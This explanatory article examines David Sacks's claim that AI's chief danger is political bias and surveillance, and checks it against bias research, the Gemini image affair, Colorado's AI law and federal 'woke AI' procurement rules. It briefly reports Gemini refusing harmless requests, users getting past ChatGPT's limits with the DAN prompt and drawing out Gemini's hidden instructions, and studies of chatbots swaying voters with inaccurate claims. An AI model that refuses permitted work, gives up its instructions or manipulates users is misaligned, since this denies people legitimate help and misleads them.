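# David Sacks's claim that the real danger of AI is "Orwellian" bias and censorship

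## What Sacks has said since 2023

David Sacks is an American technology investor, podcast host and adviser to President Donald Trump. Since 2023 he has argued that the main danger of artificial intelligence (AI) is that people in power will use it to decide what everyone else reads and believes, and later to watch them. He contrasts this with extinction risk, the danger that a very capable system could escape human control and kill everyone, which many AI researchers fear. His examples mostly involve large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce written answers.

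Sacks was chief operating officer of PayPal, founded the workplace-messaging firm Yammer and co-founded the venture capital fund Craft Ventures in 2017. In 1995 he and the investor Peter Thiel published a book attacking political correctness at Stanford University. Since 2020 he has co-hosted *All-In*, a business and technology podcast, with three other investors. In December 2024 Trump named him White House AI and crypto "czar", an informal title for a policy coordinator, and he held the post from 20 January 2025 to 26 March 2026. He has also co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of mostly outside experts, since January 2025. According to Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, he still has direct access to the president and has endorsed a midterm election operation of more than $100 million against candidates who favour tougher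 AI rules.

### The Twitter precedent

Sacks reasons from what happened on social media. Platforms employ "trust and safety" teams, which write and apply the rules on what users may post. Much of their work concerns fraud, spam, harassment and images of child abuse, but they also moderate political speech, and they restricted a good deal of it during the arguments over Russian election interference and Covid-19. Soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, he gave a group of journalists access to internal messages, and they published their findings as the "Twitter Files". The messages showed staff debating whether to restrict particular stories and accounts, and federal officials flagging posts to the company. People still dispute whether the flagging amounted to jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to restrict speech.

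Sacks considers the matter settled. He gave his fullest account of the episode in a September 2026 post on X, *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (Sacks, 2026). He wrote that companies created these teams in "media-generated panics" to censor conservatives and dissidents, and that the teams worked with left-wing non-profits to get around the First Amendment, which restrains the government but not private firms. This history is too simple, since trust and safety teams existed years before either panic. But Sacks is less concerned with the teams' origin than with the mechanism, in which a government that may not censor can get a company to do it through staff the public never sees, and outsiders learn of it only if a new owner opens the files.

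### From company staff to the government

He extended his account of the mechanism to chatbots less than three months after ChatGPT came out. The last segment of All-In's episode 116, on 17 February, was about "AI chatbot bias and problems" (All-In, 2023). According to a machine-generated summary, Summify's *Toxic out-of-control trains, regulators, and AI*, the hosts gave two main examples. ChatGPT would write a poem about President Joe Biden but not one about Trump, and Reddit users had found a prompt called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which told the chatbot to play an AI without restrictions and drew out answers that it otherwise withheld. The hosts concluded that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had laid a "trust and safety layer" over the model. The phrase is loose because "layer" covers several ways a company can shape answers: further training on human ratings, filters, or a system prompt,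 the standing instructions that users usually do not see.

Sacks called control of the layer "the power to rewrite history" and "a godlike power", as worded in All-In Podcast Summary's *Toxic out-of-control trains, regulators, and AI* (2023). The discussion included a comparison with Stalin, who had people erased from the historical record, and a reference to the former head of trust and safety at Twitter. So in early 2023 the villains were employees of a private company, while government appeared mainly as a clumsy regulator that the hosts did not trust to understand the technology. One hint of what came later is in an earlier segment on the slow press coverage of a toxic train derailment in Ohio, where the hosts complained of "elite bureaucracies" that control the story together, an idea that All-In Podcast Summary credits to Sacks.

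A year later, the target was Google, whose Gemini image generator had produced racially diverse versions of white historical figures. All-In (2024) spent nearly half an hour of its 23 February episode on whether Google was "too woke to function". The hosts looked for the cause inside the company. All-In Podcast Summary's *Google's Woke AI disaster, Nvidia smashes earnings (again), Groq's LPU breakthrough* (2024) lists Google's published AI principles among the topics. According to Summify, the following week's episode discussed diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) policies and a vocal minority of staff who could dictate what the product did. Neither summary attributes these points to Sacks specifically, though they fit his later accounts. The affair popularised the label "woke AI", which Sacks and the Trump administration use for AI whose answers lean towards progressive views, especially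 on race and sex.

By the *All-In* episode of 30 May 2025, Sacks was in the White House and his warnings now focused on government. In Speak AI's transcript, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, he says that "probably the single greatest dystopian risk" of AI is that government uses it "to control all of us". He said that before the 2024 election the country was heading for a deal in which Washington would pick two or three big AI companies as winners, and they would build "woke values" into their models in return. He thought only Trump's victory had stopped it, and that a later administration could easily revive it.

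He also described a network behind the bargain that linked Biden's AI staff to Anthropic, an AI company that later hired several of them, and to effective altruism (EA). EA is a philanthropic movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and its members include many of the people most worried about extinction. In his account, the safety advocates spread fear that helps the state gain power. He said that scaring the population is "a tried and true tactic" of people who want a stronger government, because frightened people ask for protection.

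In that conversation, Sacks called extinction risk "nonzero", said that he thinks about it all the time and agreed that people should be concerned. He put the chance that China wins the AI race at perhaps 30 per cent and said the chance of losing control of a superintelligence was "probably" much lower. He gave no figure for government control, but ranked it first among the dystopian risks because it was the only one for which he had seen "tangible evidence", meaning the Gemini affair and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. His ranking is therefore based on what he thinks has already begun to happen rather than how bad each outcome would be. Someone who multiplies probability by harm could accept all of his evidence and still rank extinction first.

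The word "Orwellian" had already come up in that episode, but in August 2025 Sacks used it for something slightly different. Fortune (2025) reported a post in which he welcomed the close competition among American AI companies because it prevented the "Orwellian" outcome of one model or faction ruling the rest. His worry here is concentration of control, whatever the winner's politics. It explains why he also champions open-source models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Even if the market shrinks to one or two firms, these models give people an alternative that neither a corporation nor the government controls.

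### "It's 1984"

Sacks brought these points together on the podcast of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm. a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) dates the episode to 3 November 2025, about three months after Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in government purchasing that Sacks had helped to design. The passage on Orwell takes about five minutes of a conversation well over an hour long, according to the timestamps in a16z crypto's *Trump's Tech Czar on Crypto, AI, and American Innovation*. In July 2026, a16z reissued the episode as one of its most discussed (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, *Replay 2025*, 2026). The wording below comes from the machine transcript in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026), which does not identify speakers. DeSoto's *Trump Tech Czar Says AI's Danger More Like Orwell's '1984' Than 'Terminator'* attributes the central lines to Sacks.

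Sacks came to the subject through state laws against algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment of, or effect on, a protected group through an automated system. Colorado, Illinois and California had each adopted some version of such a law. Sacks said that these laws make a model's developer liable, as well as the business that uses it, even where an answer is "100% true and accurate". Because a developer cannot foresee every use of its product, he saw no way to comply except to build in a "DEI layer" that checks each answer for its possible effect on a protected group and then withholds or softens it. He said this leads back to woke AI, which he also called a major objective of the Biden administration.

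Sacks then dropped the term "woke AI", which he said was "insufficient to explain what's going on" because it "somehow trivializes it". He preferred "Orwellian AI", meaning AI "that lies to you, that distorts an answer", and that rewrites history as it goes to suit the political agenda of whoever is in power. He said George Orwell, not James Cameron, had described the biggest risk of AI: "It's not the Terminator, it's 1984." Cameron directed the *Terminator* films, in which a military AI turns on humanity. In Orwell's novel, published in 1949, a ruling party alters old newspapers to match its current line and watches citizens through screens in their homes.

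Sacks's main addition in November 2025 was surveillance, which corresponds to the screens in the novel. He said AI would control what people receive and would also learn everything about them, because it would serve as their personal assistant. That made it "the perfect tool for the government to monitor and control you". From then on, he uses Orwellian AI to mean AI that distorts answers, rewrites history and watches users on behalf of those in power, and woke AI is one case of it.

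He ended the passage by saying that many of the AI regulations "fear-mongering" had produced would give the government the very control that people should fear. Later in the conversation, he said the motive was that the left needs "a central organizing catastrophe" to justify taking over the economy and the flow of information. He said climate change had lost its pull and AI was replacing it.

### Out of office

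Sacks next made the case at length on X on 5 June 2026, ten weeks after leaving his job as AI czar. He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of the big AI companies through a fund that could also block decisions harmful to Americans. *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) quotes the post extensively. Sacks wrote that state ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He argued that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should fear a central government AI more, and that the result would be much worse than the limits on social media posts during Covid. "AI won't just moderate posts; it will curate reality," he wrote. He said it could also carry out mass surveillance and make benefits depend on approved behaviour, which he likened to China's "social credit"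 system of rewards and penalties for conduct. He added that beating China would not count as winning the AI race if the US ended up with such a system itself.

The timing was awkward for Sacks because, Ma reports, Trump spoke warmly that same day of a federal "partnership" with AI companies that would give the public a share, and officials had already held early talks with executives. Sacks directed his post at Sanders and warned that AI could become a weapon against conservatives, but the objection to government ownership applies whichever party is in power. This is the closest he has come to making the argument against an administration of his own side.

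In September 2026 the safety organisations, previously a secondary part of Sacks's argument, became its main subject. Warnings from a former Anthropic researcher had caused alarm in Washington, and Basu describes an *All-In* episode that portrayed the reaction as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His X post of 18 September, which included the history of trust and safety teams, linked to a proposal on the AI Evaluator Forum's website. He read it as a plan to place "unfireable EA minders inside every AI company". In his account, the minders would censor more widely and less visibly than the Twitter teams had, and whenever a company refused them they would tell the press that it was gambling with humanity.

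Over three and a half years, Sacks has shifted the blame from OpenAI's and Google's own staff to the Biden administration and Democratic states, and then to non-profit evaluators. He added surveillance to his accusations late, but he has talked about the rewriting of history from the start, in nearly the same words, and has cited Twitter as a precedent for just as long. He defines Orwellian AI by the agenda of "the people who are in power", which could describe any government, but the culprits he names have been progressives throughout, whether or not they held office.

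Sacks is not alone in making this argument. On the a16z podcast he turned to Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, as someone who had "spoken about this quite a bit". In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen had warned that the fight over what AI is allowed to say would matter far more than the fight over social media, because people would come to deal with everything else through AI. In an April 2023 television interview, Elon Musk said that OpenAI was training its model to lie, and promised a "truth-seeking" rival. Unlike Sacks, Musk takes the risk of extinction seriously, and he offered truth-seeking partly as a protection against it.

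### The argument in premises

Put in order, the statements make a single argument with five premises.

1. AI is becoming the main source of information. As it "eats the internet", whoever shapes its answers shapes what people know.
2. Developers have already built political judgments into their models. ChatGPT in 2023 and Gemini in 2024 are the evidence that Sacks cites.
3. Governments push developers to do this, through measures such as Biden's executive order and the state laws on algorithmic discrimination.
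4. AI assistants make surveillance easy, because people confide in them and hand over their affairs.
5. Escape from human control is unlikely or distant. Sacks grants that the risk exists, but sees no sign that AI systems set goals of their own.

Sacks concludes that political control is the biggest risk of AI, and that rules justified by fear of extinction increase this risk by giving governments and their allies the means to exercise that control.

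## Are AI models politically biased, and did government make them so?

A language model tends to pick up the slant of its training text on a subject, even though nobody decided that it should. The people who rate its answers in later training can add their own slant, because their politics can affect which answers they reward. A company can also add a slant deliberately, through instructions in the system prompt or in its guidelines for raters. Only these instructions fit Sacks's picture of a political layer that somebody added.

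Language models can become politically slanted without anyone intending it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 groups of the public. Models trained only on text came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, while OpenAI's models that were also trained on human ratings had shifted towards liberal, educated and well-off people. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay and colleagues, 2024) trained models to score statements using only examples of true and false claims. Those models still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and the gap was wider in larger models. A left-leaning answer is therefore weak evidence that anyone intended the slant.

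### Google's Gemini images

The Gemini affair is Sacks's best example because it involved an instruction. Google let its chatbot generate pictures of people from the start of February 2024, and within three weeks users were posting the results. Requests for America's Founding Fathers produced Black and Native American men in eighteenth-century dress, a request for a pope produced a woman, and a request for a German soldier in 1943 produced a Black man and an Asian woman in uniform. Some users also found that Gemini refused to draw a white couple but would draw a Black one. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people on 22 February.

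Gemini passed each written request for a picture to a separate image generator and could reword the request first. Users who prompted the chatbot to reveal its instructions got text directing it to specify different ethnicities and genders wherever the user had not. Google never published the instructions, so this description of them relies on those extracts, which are consistent with the company's own account.

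Such a rule had an ordinary purpose. Image generators learn from pictures on the web, and they tend to draw only white men when asked for "a chief executive". OpenAI had made a similar change to DALL-E 2 in July 2022. Adding demographic variety is harmless for a prompt like "a doctor", but it produces historically false images for "a German soldier in 1943".

Prabhakar Raghavan, then the Google executive in charge of the product, wrote that the company's tuning had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range" and that the model had become far too cautious, refusing harmless requests. Andreessen didn't believe this explanation and wrote on X that "the apparently bizarre output is 100% intended". Sacks said much the same on the a16z podcast in 2025. "That was not an accident," he says in StationLM's transcript. "Those distorted outputs came from somewhere."

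Sacks is right that Google chose to put a rule about diversity into Gemini's image generator and hid it from users. But a picture of a Black Nazi soldier serves no obvious political agenda, and it offended many of the people the rule was supposed to help. Google wrote the rule deliberately but did not intend its worst results, which supports the charge of a "DEI layer" but not the charge that Google set out to rewrite history. Users noticed the problem within weeks because the pictures were absurd. A hidden rule that slightly tilted written answers could go unnoticed for much longer, and that should worry people who dismiss Sacks.

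### How far the models lean

*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) reports the largest measurement of political slant in models' written answers. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and collected about 180,000 judgments of the answers from 10,007 Americans. On 18 of the questions, users thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw the slant more strongly, but Democrats saw it too. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted and Google's the least, a year after the Gemini affair. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, users saw less slant and liked the answers better.

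This design measures what people perceive, which makes sense if the worry is public trust, but it can't distinguish a biased answer from an accurate one that one party dislikes.

The companies' own tests check for unequal treatment instead. In October 2025 OpenAI published results from about 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checked the replies for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI found about 30 per cent less bias in GPT-5 than in its predecessors and estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT replies showed any sign of it. That figure is low partly because people seldom ask a chatbot about politics. Strongly worded liberal prompts led to more bias in the replies than strongly worded conservative ones did.

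Anthropic followed in November with a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair requesting the same task from opposite political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. It scored its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as even-handed on 94 per cent of pairs, compared with 97 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for xAI's Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Both companies used one of their own models as the main grader, so the results call for some caution, though Anthropic ranked two competitors above itself.

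A model that treats both sides' requests equally can pass these tests and still strike most Americans as left of centre, because it may lean left when someone asks it a direct question. The results support a modest version of Sacks's second premise. The models of 2025 leaned left, but how far varied a lot between companies, and some companies were working to reduce the lean.

### Whether chatbots change minds

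Political bias in a model matters more if users adopt it, as Sacks's first premise assumes. Two large studies from December 2025 show that a chatbot can shift people's political opinions when instructed to. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*) reports an experiment in which about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research found for campaign videos. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points.

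In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing the prompt made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. The most effective technique was filling the conversation with factual claims. The researchers checked more than 466,000 of those claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Lin and colleagues found that, in all three countries they studied, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing candidates.

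So the aim of persuading can lead to distortion even if nobody asks for lies. But these models were told to win an argument, and the participants had agreed to talk about politics, unlike someone getting homework help from an ordinary chatbot that leans a little. *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2025) tested something closer to the situation Sacks describes. In that study, 299 Democrats and Republicans used chatbots, some of which had a concealed liberal or conservative lean, and people shifted towards the chatbot's side even when it went against their own party. Few people had firm views on the obscure topics used, so the study probably shows more movement than one on abortion or immigration would.

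### Biden's executive order

None of this shows whether government was responsible. Sacks said on the a16z podcast that Biden's executive order had "something like 20 pages of DEI language in it". Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The section on equity and civil rights takes up about three. It directs agencies to look for discrimination where courts, police, benefit offices, landlords or employers rely on algorithms. The order mentions bias and equity elsewhere, but reaching 20 pages would require counting a lot of material on other subjects, such as cybersecurity, biological weapons and visas for engineers.

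The order also did little to govern what private companies' chatbots could say. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws, classes it as applying mainly to government. The order mainly required developers to report the training and safety testing of their most powerful models. The passage closest to Sacks's description asked for recommendations to federal agencies on safeguards against "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs". That wording is broad, and a company hoping for federal contracts might well have treated it as a sign of what the government wanted, but it did not order companies to rewrite history.

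Gemini's images appeared three months after Biden signed the order, so it could have influenced them, but there is little evidence that it did. Google already had its own reasons to worry about bias, because its photo app had labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and it adopted a principle against "unfair bias" in 2018, during Trump's first term. OpenAI's change to DALL-E 2 came more than a year before the order. The nearest thing to a link is a set of voluntary commitments that Google and six other companies made at the White House in July 2023, which included research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination.

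The House Judiciary Committee has looked for more direct evidence of government pressure. In March 2025 its Republican chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 technology companies, including Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, for their communications with the Biden administration about moderating or suppressing content. He wanted to learn whether officials had "coerced or colluded with" them, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. No known published finding shows an official asking for Gemini's diversity rule or for a change to a model's political answers. Alphabet told the committee in September 2025 that Biden officials had repeatedly pressed it over Covid-19 videos that broke none of YouTube's rules. That supports Sacks's account of social media, but he has no equivalent document for AI.

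### Colorado and the "DEI layer"

State law gives Sacks better evidence. In All-In's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models*, from October 2025, he argued against Colorado's 2024 AI law using the example of a loan officer who assesses mortgage applications with an AI model. Race is not on the form, and the model considers only neutral facts such as credit ratings. Sacks said that if the decisions still produced a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group, Colorado could prosecute both the lender and the model's developer, even though the model's answer was truthful. He argued that this would lead to a "DEI layer" and the return of woke AI, which he called "the whole point of this Colorado law".

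Part of this is correct. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered unintended effects as well as deliberate discrimination, and it put duties on developers. But it defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", so a gap between groups could start a legal inquiry but would not by itself prove discrimination. Under federal employment law, for instance, an employer may use a test that one group passes less often if the test is related to the job and necessary for the business.

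His complaint about unforeseeable uses doesn't fit the text either. The law required developers to use "reasonable care" against known or reasonably foreseeable risks, and only those arising from a product's "intended and contracted uses". Developers who met the documentation requirements and the attorney general's rules would be presumed to have taken such care. The duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially affect decisions about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

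The law clearly covers tools that rank job applicants. Suppose one marks people down for gaps in employment, and so ranks many mothers lower. Its developer would have had to test for this, tell employers about it and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk, perhaps by giving gaps less weight. If gaps predict little about job performance, that change makes the tool more accurate. If they do predict performance, the developer faces a trade-off, and a nervous legal department might give up some accuracy to avoid a lawsuit. In that case Sacks has a point about distortion. He also has a point about the law's exemption for tools used solely to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which treats one kind of unequal treatment more leniently than another.

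Sacks replies that discrimination is already illegal, so the state can pursue the employer rather than the tool's developer. But an employer often can't see how a tool it bought reaches its scores, and a rejected applicant certainly can't. The developer is best placed to test it. The existing protection has also weakened since April 2025, when Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

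The argument is much weaker when applied to a chatbot. Sacks told the a16z hosts that because Colorado protects people with limited English, a model that said "something bad about illegal aliens" would basically violate the law. The law's protected traits include limited English proficiency and national origin, but not immigration status. More importantly, the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would not apply to a chatbot's answer about immigration and crime, however harsh, because the chatbot isn't deciding whether anyone gets a job or a mortgage.

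One clause did address what chatbots say, and Sacks would have done better to build on it. The law exempted conversational systems that give information and answer questions, provided that they had a use policy that "prohibits generating content that is discriminatory or harmful". It did not define those words. The clause probably added little in practice, since a chatbot that played no part in an important decision was outside the "high-risk" category anyway. But a cautious company would still have wanted the policy, so the state law gave companies a small incentive to restrict what their models may say.

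### From executive order to repeal

The administration adopted Sacks's reading almost entirely. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, as MeriTalk recounts. Trump then acted without Congress, and on 11 December he signed *Executive Order 14365* (Trump, 2025). The order claims that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups, but it leaves out the word "unlawful", which comes just before "differential" in the law.

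The order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and put some of their broadband funding at risk. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". That phrase suits a chatbot's statement of fact better than a hiring score, which is a prediction. The order gave Sacks's office a consulting role throughout and assigned it to help draft a national law.

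Colorado's leaders disliked the funding threat, but they also had reservations about the law. Governor Jared Polis backed a national framework and hoped for a better state bill in 2026, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025). Attorney General Phil Weiser objected to the threat but conceded that the law had "much room" for improvement, KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025) reports. The state had already delayed the law's start from February to June 2026.

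Musk's company xAI sued to invalidate Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, and the federal government joined the case two weeks later. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this was apparently the government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law since the December order. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. A department official said such laws "infect" products with "woke DEI ideology". On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while the case continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The order did not decide whether the law would have made models give false answers.

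A court may never need to settle the question, because Polis signed a replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. It removes nearly everything Sacks complained about. It drops the special duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and instead requires companies to tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision, explain a bad outcome, let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. Developers can still be liable under the state's older discrimination laws, but only where a customer used the product as the developer intended. The chatbot exemption no longer mentions discriminatory or harmful content. It now depends on whether the company markets the chatbot for important decisions and whether its policy forbids that use.

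The new law applies from 1 January 2027. The attorney general's office published draft rules in October and has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, considers that promise too vague to plan around. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the 2024 law never took effect.

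In October 2025, Sacks predicted that without a federal standard, Democratic states would ban algorithmic discrimination, the bans would promote DEI in models, and "you will see the return of woke AI at the state level". By the end of that November, All-In Predictions (2025), an anonymous website that tracks the hosts' forecasts, had found no sign of special "woke" models for particular states, and none is known to have appeared since. The closest thing to a test is in Illinois, where a law on AI in employment has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. But that law governs how employers use AI in decisions about workers, so it gives a chatbot maker little reason to change an answer about history or immigration.

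Sacks could fairly reply that his side's threats and the lawsuit stopped Colorado before the prediction could come true. They probably did make the legislature act faster, since it introduced and passed the replacement within nine days, right after the court's order. But the Colorado House Democrats say that a task force convened by the governor had spent six months working on many of the replacement's provisions.

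## The 2025 order against "woke AI"

Sacks's complaint about chatbots became federal purchasing policy six months after he joined the government. On 23 July 2025, at an event co-hosted by the *All-In* podcast, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which tells federal agencies to buy only LLMs that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* names Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, as its designers. On a call with reporters that day, Sacks said the order was about accuracy, but that of the ideological biases it targeted, "really DEI is the main one".

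To define "woke", Sacks turned to Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist known for his campaigns against DEI programmes in universities and companies. "There's only one person to call: Chris Rufo," Sacks wrote on X, in a post quoted in *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government*, an Associated Press story carried by The Star. Rufo replied that he had also helped to "identify DEI ideologies within the operating constitutions of these systems", apparently meaning the written rules by which companies train and instruct their models. So the people drafting the order were looking for the deliberate political layer that Sacks had complained about since 2023.

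### What the order requires

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, gives three examples of bias without naming any product. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, a reference to the Gemini affair. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but would do so for other races. A third generated a response telling a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All three are complaints from the right. Two concern images, although the order's binding part covers only language models.

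The order describes DEI in AI very broadly. Its description covers suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating on the basis of either, which few people would defend. It also covers the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". A model could hardly explain American politics without mentioning these concepts, and the order doesn't distinguish between explaining a concept and endorsing it.

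This description is in the preamble, while the rules are the two Unbiased AI Principles. Under truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under ideological neutrality, it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

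That exception is broad. A company could tell its model to favour free-market solutions and still qualify, as long as users could easily find the instruction. The order also told the White House budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results, and to avoid demanding a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The office also had to allow for technical limits, which was sensible because no developer can guarantee that an LLM will always be truthful.

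If a vendor breaks the principles and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of taking the model out of service. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, which cover intelligence work and much of what the military does.

### From the memo to the contracts

The budget office issued its instructions on 11 December 2025 in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, signed by its director, Russell Vought (Vought, 2025). The memo repeats the neutrality principle almost word for word but leaves out "such as DEI". The word "woke" appears only where the memo cites the order's title (Axios, *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, 2025).

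Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores (a "model card" or similar), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Large AI companies already publish most of this. An agency that wants more can ask for system prompts, details of content filters and the results of bias tests. It can also ask what the vendor changed to comply with any government other than the federal one, including changes made for a state law such as Colorado's, which the administration criticized in another order on the same day.

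Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. The law firm Crowell & Moring considered the memo fairly limited, writing in *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) that it "does not prohibit the purchasing of any particular LLM". The firm also warned contractors about the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly mislead the government to get paid. Agencies must treat the disclosures as a condition of payment, so a contractor could face penalties over an inaccurate model card.

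The Energy Department went further in a letter to its contracting officers on 8 May 2026. The letter, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, includes a clause under which a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Contractors must test for this, where feasible with paired prompts like those Anthropic used, and recheck the model every year. If officials find systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at its own expense or risk losing payment and eventually the contract. The clause doesn't yet apply to the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories.

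The executive order forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding ideology. The Energy Department's clause also covers unintended slant, which the research on training shows is common. Sacks objected to Colorado's law because it made developers responsible for unintended effects on racial groups, but his own order has led to a contract that does the same for political viewpoints.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, took longer to settle its terms. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), restored DEI as the example of a forbidden dogma and dropped the exception for judgments that users can see, so a vendor could no longer comply simply by being open about its instructions. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026)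 found that the June version was looser in most respects but stricter on bias. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final clause, issued at the end of September, left out most of the neutrality language.

| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the AI follows both principles | Ensure that the model follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
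| Ban on encoding ideology | Yes, with DEI as the example of a dogma | Yes, without mentioning DEI | Removed |
| Government's own bias tests | Allowed, and can stay secret | Allowed, but officials must reveal them if they act against a vendor for bias | Allowed, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Decommissioning costs | Vendor pays reasonable costs | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

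Contractors had argued that they could not deliver neutrality because many of them resell or build on other companies' models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes one trade coalition as writing that firms in that position "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the final version of the GSA clause with "Hallelujah". But *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) notes that vendors must still show on request how they test for compliance with the Unbiased AI Principles, which the clause no longer spells out.

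The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's normal regulations that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or writes a formal rule. The formal rule is still to come. GSA planned to add the clause to its main government-wide contracts on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Pentagon sent its own guidance on the two principles to acquisition leaders in October (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

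No vendor is publicly known to have lost a contract under the order. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about limits on military use of the company's models and is based on other laws.

### A question about systemic racism

Suppose a federal housing agency puts a chatbot on its website, and a visitor asks whether systemic racism explains why Black Americans are less likely to own their homes. Some of the facts are well established. Fewer than half of Black households own their homes, compared with nearly three-quarters of white households. From the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration refused to insure mortgages in many Black neighbourhoods, which made it much harder to buy there. Researchers still disagree about how much of today's gap comes from that history, from current discrimination, and from differences in income, age and family structure.

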